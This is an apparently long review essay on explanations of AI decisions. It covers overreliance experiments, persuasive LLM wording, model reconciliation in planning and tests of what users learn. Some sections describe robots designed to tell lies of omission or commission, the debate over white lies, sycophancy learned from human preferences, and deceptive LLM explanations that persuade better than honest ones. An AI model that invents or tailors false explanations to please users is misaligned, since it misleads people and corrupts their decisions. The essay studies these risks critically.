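In the paper's table, people who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. For traces, this doesn't match the paper's main claim that traces and supporting explanations "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness". People who saw the supporting explanation did accept wrong answers more often, but only by 3.8 percentage points. With about 100 wrong answers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly 10 points lower to 18 points higher.

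Palod and colleagues also state that traces and supporting explanations significantly increased "false trust", which they define as the share of answers judged right that were actually wrong. But false trust was highest in the group with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. They suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. That is plausible, but the figures still don't show that explanations increased false trust.

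The significance tests do not support the headline claim either, because they compare each group only with the group that saw arguments for and against. People who saw the supporting explanation had 1.73 times that group's odds of accepting a wrong answer (p = 0.017). This is reasonable evidence that a one-sided explanation is worse for spotting errors than a two-sided one, but not that it is worse than no explanation.

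The two-sided group also made more correct judgments than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). This result is less secure than it looks, because in a simpler comparison in the same paper the advantage was 7.3 points, with an interval from 2.6 points worse to 17.0 points better.

Participants' reports of their own understanding give critics of fluent explanations a better argument. After each problem, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the supporting explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The model that wrote the supporting explanations had received only the question and the answer, so it had no information about how R1 reached that answer. R1 generated the reasoning traces before answering, though they may leave out what mattered.

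People also judged the answer right more often when they found the trace helpful (86.7% of the time) than when they did not (35.6%). The helpful traces may have persuaded them. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so they may also have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

### Plain and persuasive wording

If persuasive explanations make people trust AI too much, more persuasive wording should lead them to accept more wrong answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Participants read a few facts about a person and predicted whether that person earned above a certain amount, or read about a student and predicted whether the student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters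 also saw its written explanation, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy did not reliably differ between the groups. Reliance rose, but only the neutral explanations reliably increased it compared with showing the model's prediction alone. Reliance seemed to fall again with the most extreme wording, perhaps because people recognised a sales pitch. People also took much longer to respond to this wording.

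In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in reliance seemed to come from cases in which the prediction was wrong. The result needs replicating, but it fits what Bansal and colleagues saw with beer reviews. It also suggests that warnings about pushy or emotional language would miss the explanations most likely to affect people, which read like ordinary, sober prose. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, found more generally that someone can adjust an explanation's wording so that people keep trusting a wrong output.

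### With the evidence one click away

Explanations did not reliably make people rely too much on the AI when they could easily read the evidence themselves. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and they could open two evidence documents by clicking boxes in the same window.

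One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. The third group saw text that only repeated the verdict and the AI's certainty.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts used | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Wrong verdicts used | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| People who opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

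The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant. People in all three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, which made them much better at separating right from wrong than the people who judged the exam problems. The tasks differ in many ways, but this fits the idea that people judge answers better when the answers are easier to check, since almost anyone can compare a claim about windmills with two short documents.

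Explanations replaced some checking, as the bottom row of the table shows. Participants often treated an explanation as a summary of the evidence and opened fewer documents. This did not measurably harm their decisions, but an explanation that misreported the documents could have done more damage. Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, though both correlations were small.

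Warren and colleagues had no group without access to the evidence, so they can't say how much the evidence reduced overreliance. Their study also made caution easy, because participants could pick "do more research" without having to do any, whereas a loan officer who sends a case back creates work for someone.

### Arguments for and against

Giving both sides has some of the most encouraging results of any remedy for overreliance. In the exam experiment, it was the only format in which people accepted both more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone, although the sample was small.

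Bansal and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. When they highlighted the evidence for both possible verdicts on a review, people were no more accurate overall than when they saw only the AI's confidence. A confidence score already gives users a reason to doubt some answers, so it was harder to beat than the bare answer that Palod and colleagues compared with the two-sided explanation.

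The quality of the opposing argument probably matters a lot. Palod and colleagues reproduce an argument against a correct answer to a calculus problem. The argument lists possible errors, that someone might have misapplied a rule about symmetry or slipped up in a later step, but doesn't identify an actual mistake. A model can write similar objections to any answer. In a loan case, "the income figure may be out of date" would be just as uninformative if it appeared on every application.

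Empty doubts could also mislead people who already know the answer. Participants who said they knew at once how to solve an exam problem judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, but 61.5% when they saw both sides. Few people were that confident, so the difference may be due to chance. Participants who thought they might solve the problem with more time did better when they saw both sides (64.0% correct) than when they saw only the answer (47.4%).

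### Links to sources

Citing sources gives users something outside the explanation to check. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment led by Sunnie Kim, in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when those answers listed sources. But participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the benefit came partly from the reputation of the sources, which the experimenters had chosen for their quality. A real system that cites poor sources could gain unearned credibility in the same way.

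In the researchers' own experiment, where the documents opened beside the verdict, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. The comparison isn't exact, because they had designed the task around evidence, but people are surely more likely to look at a passage on the same page than to follow a link.

People can also judge evidence by its surface features. When Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources, some participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were from their format and language, or from whether they contained statistics. Checking only whether a document contains statistics would not catch made-up ones.

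### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach makes people think before they can rely on the AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions of this approach with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. In one version, they made their own choice and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

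Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than those who don't. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective version.

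The pooled result doesn't show how much deciding first contributed. In principle, it should help because users have already solved the problem, so comparing their answer with the AI's takes almost no extra effort. But this is not enough if they defer to the AI whenever the two answers differ. In the loan experiment by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, everyone decided first, and people who used the language-model chat still kept only 11% of their right answers when the model was wrong.

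Making people think can also lead them to reject good advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested reduced acceptance of correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. If a system is usually right, a small drop in acceptance of its right answers can cancel out the benefit of a much larger drop in acceptance of its wrong ones.

### Questions instead of answers

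A design that demands more of the user would give no recommendation. Instead of "refuse, because income is low", the system might display a question for the loan officer, such as which of the applicant's debts will be paid off this year. The officer would then have no answer to accept without thinking. This design should work best for users who could reach a good decision themselves but might overlook something. It should work worst for users like those in the exam experiment, who would be unable to answer such questions.

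None of these experiments tested it. The closest is the one in which Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues told a language model to check its users' understanding. The model asked more questions, but people learned no more, and the experiment measured learning rather than the ability to reject bad advice. In a related proposal, which Warren and colleagues call evaluative AI, the system would set out the evidence for and against each possible decision without choosing one.

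### Checking where errors are likely

All of these remedies require the same effort on every case, even though errors may cluster, as in the example of the self-employed applicants with irregular incomes. The AI's own confidence can help locate those errors. When Bansal and colleagues divided 50 reviews into halves by the AI's confidence, seven of its eight mistakes were in the less confident half.

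If each error costs $1 and a check has a 90% chance of catching it, checking a review in the less confident half saves 25 cents on average, and checking one in the other half saves less than 4 cents. At 10 cents per check, checking all 50 reviews costs $5.00 and prevents an average of $7.20 in losses, a gain of $2.20. Checking only the less confident 25 costs $2.50 and prevents an average of $6.30, a gain of $3.80.

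Bansal and colleagues tried to direct people's attention with an adaptive explanation, which showed only the evidence for the AI's answer when its confidence was high and the evidence for both answers when it was low. People agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence reviews, but their final accuracy was no better than when they saw the confidence score alone. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews, so disagreeing more often helped only if people could tell which seven were wrong. Similarly, a loan officer who learns that the model's confidence is low for an applicant has good reason to look more closely, but also needs evidence to check, such as the payment record or this year's tax return.

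## Whether fitting an explanation to expectations makes it less true

A loan officer may look more closely at a decision because its confidence score is low or because it is surprising. Surprise is often what makes people ask for an explanation. If the officer expected an approval, an explainer with that information can explain why the model refused the loan instead of approving it. It could equally use the information to give a false reason that the officer will accept.

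### A lower grade than expected

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied surprise in an online course where learners graded one another's essays. An algorithm combined the grades for each essay and adjusted them for harsh or unreliable graders. The 103 learners in the study had also graded their own essays, which showed what grades they expected. Kizilcec counted an expectation as violated if a learner's own grade was more than two points above the final grade.

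Every learner saw the final grade. One group saw little else, a second also read how the algorithm adjusted grades, and a third saw the individual peer grades and adjustments as well. The learners then rated how fair and accurate the grading was, how much they trusted their peers and how well they understood the process. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What learners saw | Grade about as expected | Grade lower than expected |
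|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and individual peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Describing the procedure closed the gap in trust between disappointed learners and the rest, but showing the peer grades reopened it. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Among learners who got roughly the grade they expected, trust did not vary reliably with the amount of information.

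This is evidence about trust more than about understanding. The description of the procedure included the phrase "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have followed, let alone checked. It may have worked partly like the placebic explanations in the diet app. A learner would need the peer grades to dispute the result, yet the disappointed learners who saw them trusted the system least, so a designer who cared only about trust would hide the grades. The groups were also small, with 30 to 39 people in each before Kizilcec divided them by expectation.

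### What surprised users want to know

People often explain an event by contrasting it with the one their listener expected. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *That's (not) the output I expected!*, tested whether AI explanations should do the same. They showed 181 people the categories a classifier had assigned to various texts. Some explanations were factual and gave the reason the classifier chose that category, while others gave the reason it chose that category instead of another.

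Factual explanations suited outputs that people expected. For unexpected outputs, neither factual nor contrasting explanations seemed appropriate, although the contrasting ones contained some of what people needed. Knowing what a user expected therefore helps identify when a factual explanation is enough, but not what to say when the user is surprised.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems* (2022), Riveiro and Thill then asked people what explanations they wanted. When the output matched expectations, most people wanted none. When it did not, people who chose from a list disagreed about what they wanted, while those who answered in their own words slightly favoured an account of how the system worked internally. Riveiro (2024) reports in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* that this second group had 55 participants.

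This preference makes sense if people take a surprise as a sign that their mental model is wrong, because an explanation of one output may not correct that model. But these studies measured what people wanted and did not test whether they could predict the classifier's output afterwards.

### When the user is right to be surprised

Sometimes an output is unexpected because it is wrong. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people judge how well six applicants suited an office job. Participants saw each CV and a suitability score from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw bar charts showing how five features, such as work experience and final grade, had affected each score.

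The researchers designed the charts to expose the errors. One showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against them, although the CV on the same page listed an above-average grade. Participants found the inaccurate scores more surprising than the accurate ones. But those who saw the charts kept their own ratings closer to the inaccurate scores than participants who didn't see them. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference to the ratings. The charts also raised people's sense of understanding the algorithm, from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale.

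The charts were not tailored to anyone's expectations, so the experiment doesn't show what tailoring would add. But it does show a danger in treating surprise as something the explainer should remove. A participant who was surprised by a low score had noticed something real, and the chart seems to have given them a reason to discount it.

### The smallest true correction

An explainer can address a user's surprise without inventing anything by correcting the belief that caused it. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) formalized this idea for planning programs in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. The program chooses the best plan according to its own model of the situation, but the user has a different mental model, in which another plan looks better. Model reconciliation means finding the smallest change to the user's mental model that makes the program's plan look best.

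Let P be the planner's model, U the user's mental model and π the planner's plan. Write cost(π, M) for the cost of π according to a model M. An explanation E is a set of corrections to U that meets three conditions:

1. Every correction in E agrees with P.
2. In the corrected model, π is at least as cheap as every other plan π′: cost(π, U + E) ≤ cost(π′, U + E).
3. No smaller set of corrections meets the first two conditions.

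Suppose a route planner sends a driver round the ring road, which costs £12. The driver expected to cross a bridge for £8 and doesn't know it is closed. A tunnel would cost £15 in fuel and time, plus a £4 toll that the driver also doesn't know about. The explainer can tell the driver about the closure, the toll, both or neither.

| Corrections given | Bridge | Ring road | Tunnel | Cheapest route for the driver |
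|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £8 | £12 | £15 | Bridge |
| Toll | £8 | £12 | £19 | Bridge |
| Bridge | Closed | £12 | £15 | Ring road |
| Bridge and toll | Closed | £12 | £19 | Ring road |

The smallest explanation is "The bridge is closed." The two models also differ on the toll, but the tunnel costs more than the ring road with or without it, so the driver doesn't need that detail.

The first condition makes the explanation faithful, because the planner did reject the bridge for being closed. But if the planner's map is out of date, the bridge may be open, and the explanation would then misinform the driver about the road even though it correctly describes the planner's reasons.

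This design can also represent false beliefs, which the overlay user model in Moore and Paris's Lisp advisor could not. The applicant's belief in a minimum income would be a rule in U but not in P. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) applies the approach to robots that help people, including cases where the robot and its user disagree about the state of the world.

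Chakraborti and colleagues tested their method on standard planning problems. They made the "human" models by randomly deleting facts from the planner's model. With ten differences between the models, the smallest explanations needed two or three corrections in one set of problems and one or two in another. In a third set, with five differences, the smallest explanations needed four or five. The search can be slow, because ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of corrections. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

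No people took part. The method assumes that the explainer already knows exactly what the user believes and that the user can work out the best plan from the corrected facts. If its model of the user is wrong, the explainer could correct a belief the user never held.

### Which correction comes next

A small explanation can fail when the user learns another true fact. Suppose a new slip road has cut the tunnel's running cost from £15 to £10, and the planner knows this but the driver doesn't. With the toll, the tunnel costs £14, so the ring road is still the best choice. The driver hears that the bridge is closed and accepts the plan. A neighbour then mentions the slip road, and the driver, who has never heard of the toll, concludes that the tunnel costs £10 and the planner made a mistake.

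Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanation here is that the bridge is closed and the tunnel has a £4 toll. It includes a detail that didn't matter to the first question but keeps later information from undoing the answer.

The order of the corrections matters too. If the driver hears about the bridge, then the toll, then the slip road, the ring road looks cheapest after every step. If the slip road comes before the toll, the plan looks wrong until the driver hears about the toll, and a driver who stops listening before then reaches the wrong conclusion. The 2017 method treats corrections as an unordered set of equally important items, so it can't rank one order above the other.

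Later work takes more account of the user. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites research in which people valued some corrections more than others that were equivalent in theory. A designer can reflect this by weighting each correction, which leaves the search unchanged. In another version, described in Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, the system questions the user before and during the explanation. Each answer narrows down what the user might believe, and therefore which correction should come next.

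Those questions can also reveal a false belief that suits the explainer. If the driver wrongly thinks the tunnel is shut at night, the explainer can shorten the explanation by not mentioning the toll. Chakraborti and Kambhampati find this omission worrying, although it satisfies the formal requirements. The driver hears only true statements and accepts the right plan, but partly for a false reason, and the same belief may lead to a needless detour another night.

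### The same search without the truth

If a designer removes the first condition, the same procedure can produce falsehoods. Chakraborti and Kambhampati imagine a supervisor, Dave, who asks a robot to photograph a swimming pool in a damaged building. Dave's blueprint shows a direct route through a door, so the robot's long detour puzzles him. The true explanation has to correct the blueprint in two places where rubble blocks the way.

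One false statement would also make the detour look like the best route. The robot could tell Dave that the door doesn't exist, or that rubble is blocking the door itself. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first a lie of omission, because it denies something in the robot's own model, and the second a lie of commission, because it adds something that isn't in that model.

The unrestricted search includes every true explanation, so the shortest explanation it finds is never longer than the shortest true one, and is sometimes shorter, as it was for Dave. The same holds for any other quality a designer might maximise, such as how satisfied the user feels. Truth has to be a separate requirement, because a search for satisfying explanations will return a false one whenever it scores higher than every true one.

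A designer could go further and drop the requirement that the plan be best in the planner's own model. A route planner that earned commission from the tunnel could then tell the driver that the bridge and the ring road were both closed. The explanation would fit the driver's other beliefs without revealing the commission.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that somebody has to deliberately program outright lies of this kind. Searching for lies is also harder than searching for true corrections, because there are far more possible falsehoods than differences between the two models. Neither is much protection with a language model, which can write a plausible reason without searching through sets of facts or being programmed to deceive.

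### The argument over white lies

The case for allowing some false explanations is that they can help the person who hears them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, consider a rescue team with limited communication in a building after an earthquake. A short falsehood might save time the team needs to find victims. They compare this with medicine, where an ancient text advised doctors to conceal most things from patients in case the truth worsened their condition. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the more ordinary example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

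Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about the rescue case. Participants read that a teammate wanted an explanation for a strange route, and that falsely saying a door was blocked would be shorter than telling the truth. Some imagined telling this lie to a human teammate, some judged a robot that told it to a human, and some imagined telling it to a robot. Approval was highest, at about 60%, when the lie was told to a robot. When participants learned that the teammate would probably find out, approval still outweighed disapproval only when the teammate was a robot.

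In another case in the survey, the speaker explained the route by saying that two parts of the building were not connected. This was true, but the speaker had not used it to plan the route. Only 15% of respondents with a human teammate objected, and more than half approved. That seems reasonable for a rescuer who needs to know where the walls are. But a refused applicant who wants to contest the decision isn't helped by a fact about their finances that played no part in it.

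The main argument against deceiving people is that they deal with the same system many times, and a lie that helps once can make them lose trust in the system when they discover it. Chakraborti and Kambhampati note that support for deceiving patients has fallen among both doctors and patients, and that when deception led to failed treatment, the verdict nearly always went against the doctor. They conclude that designers should either avoid deception or get people's consent in advance, and should have to show that it brings real long-term benefits.

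False explanations also leave people with false beliefs. If Dave believes that the door doesn't exist, he won't send anyone through it even after a crew has cleared the rubble. The robot's designers can't foresee every decision that will depend on knowing about the door.

A false account of how a model reached its decision is a lie about the system itself, which may bother people more than a lie about rubble. QUT, the Queensland University of Technology, describes a later survey in which 498 people read stories about lying robots and approved of some lies but not others. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) reports that about half of those who read about a robot pretending to have an ability it lacked called the lie unjustifiable, and that people tended to blame unacceptable lies on the robots' developers or owners.

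### A chatbot's picture of its user

A language model has no rule that every correction must be true, but it does infer characteristics of its user. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a tool that displays a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during a conversation, with a confidence percentage for each. The user can correct an estimate, for example by setting gender to male, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer to match.

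Changing an answer to suit the user is not a fault in itself. If a chatbot estimates that someone left school at 16, it might reasonably avoid the word "coefficient". But giving that person a different reason than other users get for the same refusal would be a fault.

The risk comes partly from training. Language models often tell people what they seem to want to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. When models are trained on human preferences, a rater who prefers a falsehood that confirms their view rewards it as if it were true. This is the same unrestricted search, now maximising approval, so truth counts only as far as raters can recognise it.

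Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 23,840 responses from 1,192 people in an experiment on AI explanations of true and false information (*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*). The deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. The published version, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025), reaches the same conclusion, and MIT Media Lab adds that deceptive reasoning made people believe false information more than they did without AI.

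One possible reason is that a deceptive explainer isn't limited to true reasons and can use whichever sound best. But the experiment was about public misinformation, so it doesn't show how people respond when a model misdescribes its own decision. It also doesn't isolate the effect of fitting a falsehood to what a particular person already believes.

### Changing the words and changing the claims

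Supporters of tailored explanations want the explainer to adapt its wording, while critics fear that it will adapt its claims. The refused loan shows that some cases fall between changing the wording and changing the claims. Compared with the borrower on £42,000, the applicant lost the most points for low income.

| What the explainer adapts | Example | Effect on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | It says "what you owe" instead of "liabilities" | None |
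| Order | It starts with debt, which the applicant can pay off soonest | None, if the other reasons follow |
| Selection | It mentions only debt | Every statement is true, but the applicant may think debt mattered most |
| Comparison | It uses the borrower on £35,000, because the applicant expects missed payments to be the main reason | The "main reason" now depends on what the applicant expects |
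| Claim | It confirms that the lender has a minimum income | The explanation is false |

The selection and comparison rows are troublesome because checking each sentence against the target model would reveal no error. An explainer could agree with every applicant about the main reason by choosing a convenient borrower to compare each one with. The remedy is to set the comparison and the full list of contributions before the explainer learns the applicant's expectations. The user model can then affect the wording and order, and anything the first message omits should remain available.

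TalkToModel and SNAPE-PM already keep the claims separate from the wording. In an ordinary chatbot, one network produces both together, from an input that includes everything the user has said. Telling the chatbot to adapt only its style may help, but nothing in the design enforces that instruction.

Researchers can test whether a chatbot keeps its claims steady. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, establishes what a model "believes" by asking a neutral question three times and then asking two more about related details. If the answers are consistent, a later statement that contradicts them counts as a lie instead of a mistake. A lender could adapt this method by asking its chatbot neutrally why the model refused an application, then asking again in separate conversations where the applicant blames income, debt or missed payments. If the chatbot's reason changes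 to match the applicant's suspicion, and varies more than it does when the lender repeats the neutral question, that is a sign of flattery.

The applicant's remarks might contain new facts that should change the answer, such as a debt they have just repaid. Chen and colleagues' approach avoids this problem by changing the chatbot's estimate of the user without changing the conversation. If the chatbot's stated reason for the refusal changes when only the estimated education does, it has changed a claim that it should have kept the same.

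A chatbot could pass both tests by giving everyone the same false reason, so the lender would still have to check that reason against the target model. The travel assistant that told David it had chosen parks because he was bringing a child would need a similar check. Someone would have to delete his remark about the child, run the assistant again several times and see whether it still recommended the same place.

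## How to find out what a user has learned

Rerunning the travel assistant could show whether its explanation was true, but not what David learned from it. He might now be able to predict what the assistant will recommend for his next trip, or he might only feel that he can. Asking him is the easiest way to find out, but his answer would be weak evidence.

People can like an explanation for bad reasons. Some users of the mood meter preferred the plain gauge because they wrongly thought it understood context. People's reports of their own understanding are no more reliable, since most users who got empty explanations from the diet app felt they had understood the app. Correct answers are better evidence, unless users can still get them from the explainer, as the health workers who used TalkToModel could.

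### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) shows how much these measures can differ. The experiment compared the same students' performance in school maths with and without a chatbot's help, though it did not test their understanding of an AI model.

Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbooks. Others could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chat with the language model GPT-4. The rest could also use GPT Tutor, which had the solutions and a list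 of common mistakes and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

| Average mark | Books only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The figures for each chatbot are its estimated effect added to the average for the classes that had only books. GPT Base raised practice marks by almost half but lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks but made no reliable difference to exam marks. Anyone who looked only at practice marks would have concluded that both chatbots were teaching a great deal.

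The students misjudged the chatbots too. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam than students who had only books, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports that even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

Bastani and colleagues think students mostly copied answers from GPT Base. The most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent that message themselves, the reply was correct only 51% of the time. On problems where GPT Base tended to reason wrongly, its users got lower practice marks, but their marks on the matching exam problems were not reliably lower. Students who had learned the faulty reasoning should have repeated it in the exam, so they probably learned little of GPT Base's reasoning, right or wrong.

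The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. The 17% comes from an analysis that adjusts for students' earlier grades and other differences. In the simpler comparison that the researchers registered in advance, the fall was 3.5 percentage points, or about 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.7 points. GPT-4 is also an old model now, although FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the work that leads to learning.

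People can also learn from a language model's help. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people maths problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the people with ChatGPT's hints learned reliably more than those with none, though the two hint groups did not differ reliably from each other. Practice marks, however, can't show whether a user has learned.

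### Feeling sure after an ordinary chat

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared felt and measured understanding directly. They built Deep3, a website with several versions of a chatbot, and tested it on 85 people aged 19 to 27, most of them students. Each person used one of four versions:

- an ordinary chatbot that gave a single full answer
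- one that asked users to explain its answer back in their own words
- one that offered counterarguments and questions about likely misconceptions
- one that guided users step by step and held back the solution

Participants used the chatbot to learn about an academic concept and solve a puzzle about finding a coin with a balance scale. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked against a fixed scheme.

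People with the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65, but had the lowest scores of any group: 1.90 out of 3 on the question about the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle question. People who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher on the question about it, at 2.36 out of 3. Explaining it probably showed them what they had missed.

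Critics of fluent explanations would predict this pattern, but the statistics support only part of it. Scores on the puzzle question differed reliably among the four groups (p = 0.016), mainly because people with step-by-step guidance did much better than those with the ordinary chatbot, but scores on the concept question did not (p = 0.156). It is unclear whether felt understanding differed reliably, because the statistical results Eleftheriou and colleagues list for it are nearly identical to those for the marked questions.

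The comparison also involved more than conversational style, because the three special versions gave shorter answers and only they offered summaries and quizzes. A rating of 4.65 out of 5 can't be compared with a mark of 1.90 out of 3, because nobody has established what mark people who give such a rating expect to get. To measure overconfidence, researchers have to ask people how many questions they think they got right.

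### Predicting the target model

Unlike a maths exam, a test of how well someone understands an AI model has no obvious subject, so it first has to specify what there is to know. Kim and colleagues proposed that language models teach people about the models themselves. Because nobody can inspect a person's mental model directly, they suggest testing what the person can do with it.

Let x be an input to the target model and y its output. A concept is a function f that assigns a value c to each input and output:

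c = f(x, y)

The concept c can be simple, such as whether the model refuses a request. It can also be subjective, such as whether the model would rate a given reply as good, or have no everyday meaning, such as whether a particular neuron becomes active. After the conversation, the user sees new inputs, sometimes with outputs, and guesses the value of c for each. The researcher compares the guesses with the target model's values. For the lender, the input x is an application, and c is "approve" or "refuse".

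This is a test of simulatability with a person as the predictor. The right answer is whatever the target model does, even if the model makes a bad decision. If the lender's model refuses a borrower who would certainly have repaid, a user who predicts "approve" has answered incorrectly, even though the loan should have been approved.

Kim and colleagues describe a different test for people who want to improve a model. Here f measures something people care about, such as whether an answer is correct. The user applies what they learned in the conversation to change the model M into a new version, M′, and succeeds if

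average of f(x, M′(x)) > average of f(x, M(x))

Suppose a developer learns by talking to a lender's language model that it sometimes reads weekly pay as monthly pay. The developer adds an instruction about this, and wrong refusals fall from 12 in 100 to 5. This drop is good evidence of understanding if the developer predicted it, but much weaker evidence if the developer tried ten instructions and kept the one that worked. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such a test may only measure improvement in the model, which other methods might achieve just as well.

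### What three more right answers are worth

Suppose a user predicts the decisions of the lender's model on 40 new applications, of which the model approves 28. Someone who knows only that the model usually approves applications can answer "approve" every time and get 28 right, or 70%. A score of 70% on this test is therefore no evidence that the user understands the model.

The user gets 30 of 40 right before talking with the explainer, and 33 of a different but equally hard 40 afterwards. As with normalized simulatability gain, the improvement is easier to judge as a share of the errors the user made at first.

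The user made ten errors at first and later avoided three of them. But people also improve because seeing 40 applications gets them used to the task. A control group that practises without the explainer shows how much of the improvement comes from practice alone.

| | Right before | Right after | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing "approve" | 28 | 28 | None |
| User who talked with the explainer | 30 | 33 | 3 of 10 |
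| Control group, on average | 30 | 32 | 2 of 10 |

Practice accounts for two of the three extra right answers, so the best estimate of the explainer's contribution is one application in 40.

One user's extra right answer could easily be luck, so the researcher needs many users. Suppose users truly get one more application right on average, and individual improvements typically vary by about three applications either way. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is 16 × (spread ÷ benefit)², which gives 16 × 3² = 144 for about an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. The bike-rental experiment, one of the few to test people after removing the assistant, had 42 people across both groups.

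The control group also determines what the result means. If the control group gets no explanation, the experiment tests whether the explainer helps at all. To test whether conversation helps, researchers would need to give the control group the same facts in a fixed text. A third group, given explanations that contain no useful information, would show whether people try harder simply because something seems to be teaching them.

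A total score can also hide what a user has learned. One user might score 33 by recognising 27 of the 28 approvals and 6 of the 12 refusals, and another by recognising 24 of the approvals and 9 of the refusals. The second user's knowledge would be much more useful to an auditor looking for unfair refusals.

### A test that is harder to pass by accident

A user with a false belief can still score well on ordinary cases. The loan applicant who concluded that the lender requires a minimum income of £45,000 could use that rule alone to make predictions for the 40 applications. If the rule agrees with the model on 34 of them, the applicant scores 34 (85%), higher than the user who scored 33.

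The remedy is to include surprising cases, where a plausible wrong belief would lead the user to predict a different answer from the target model's. Examples are the approved borrower on £23,000 and the refused applicant on £45,000 with a third missed payment. The user who believes the model requires a minimum income would get all ten wrong on a test of ten such cases.

Researchers could find surprising cases without guessing at people's beliefs by asking people who have seen no explanation to predict the model's output, then keeping the cases that most of them get wrong. They would need to mix these with ordinary cases that look similar, or users would learn to give whichever answer seemed less likely. They should report scores for the surprising and ordinary cases separately, because a score on cases chosen to be difficult is a poor estimate of how often someone will predict the model correctly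 in daily use.

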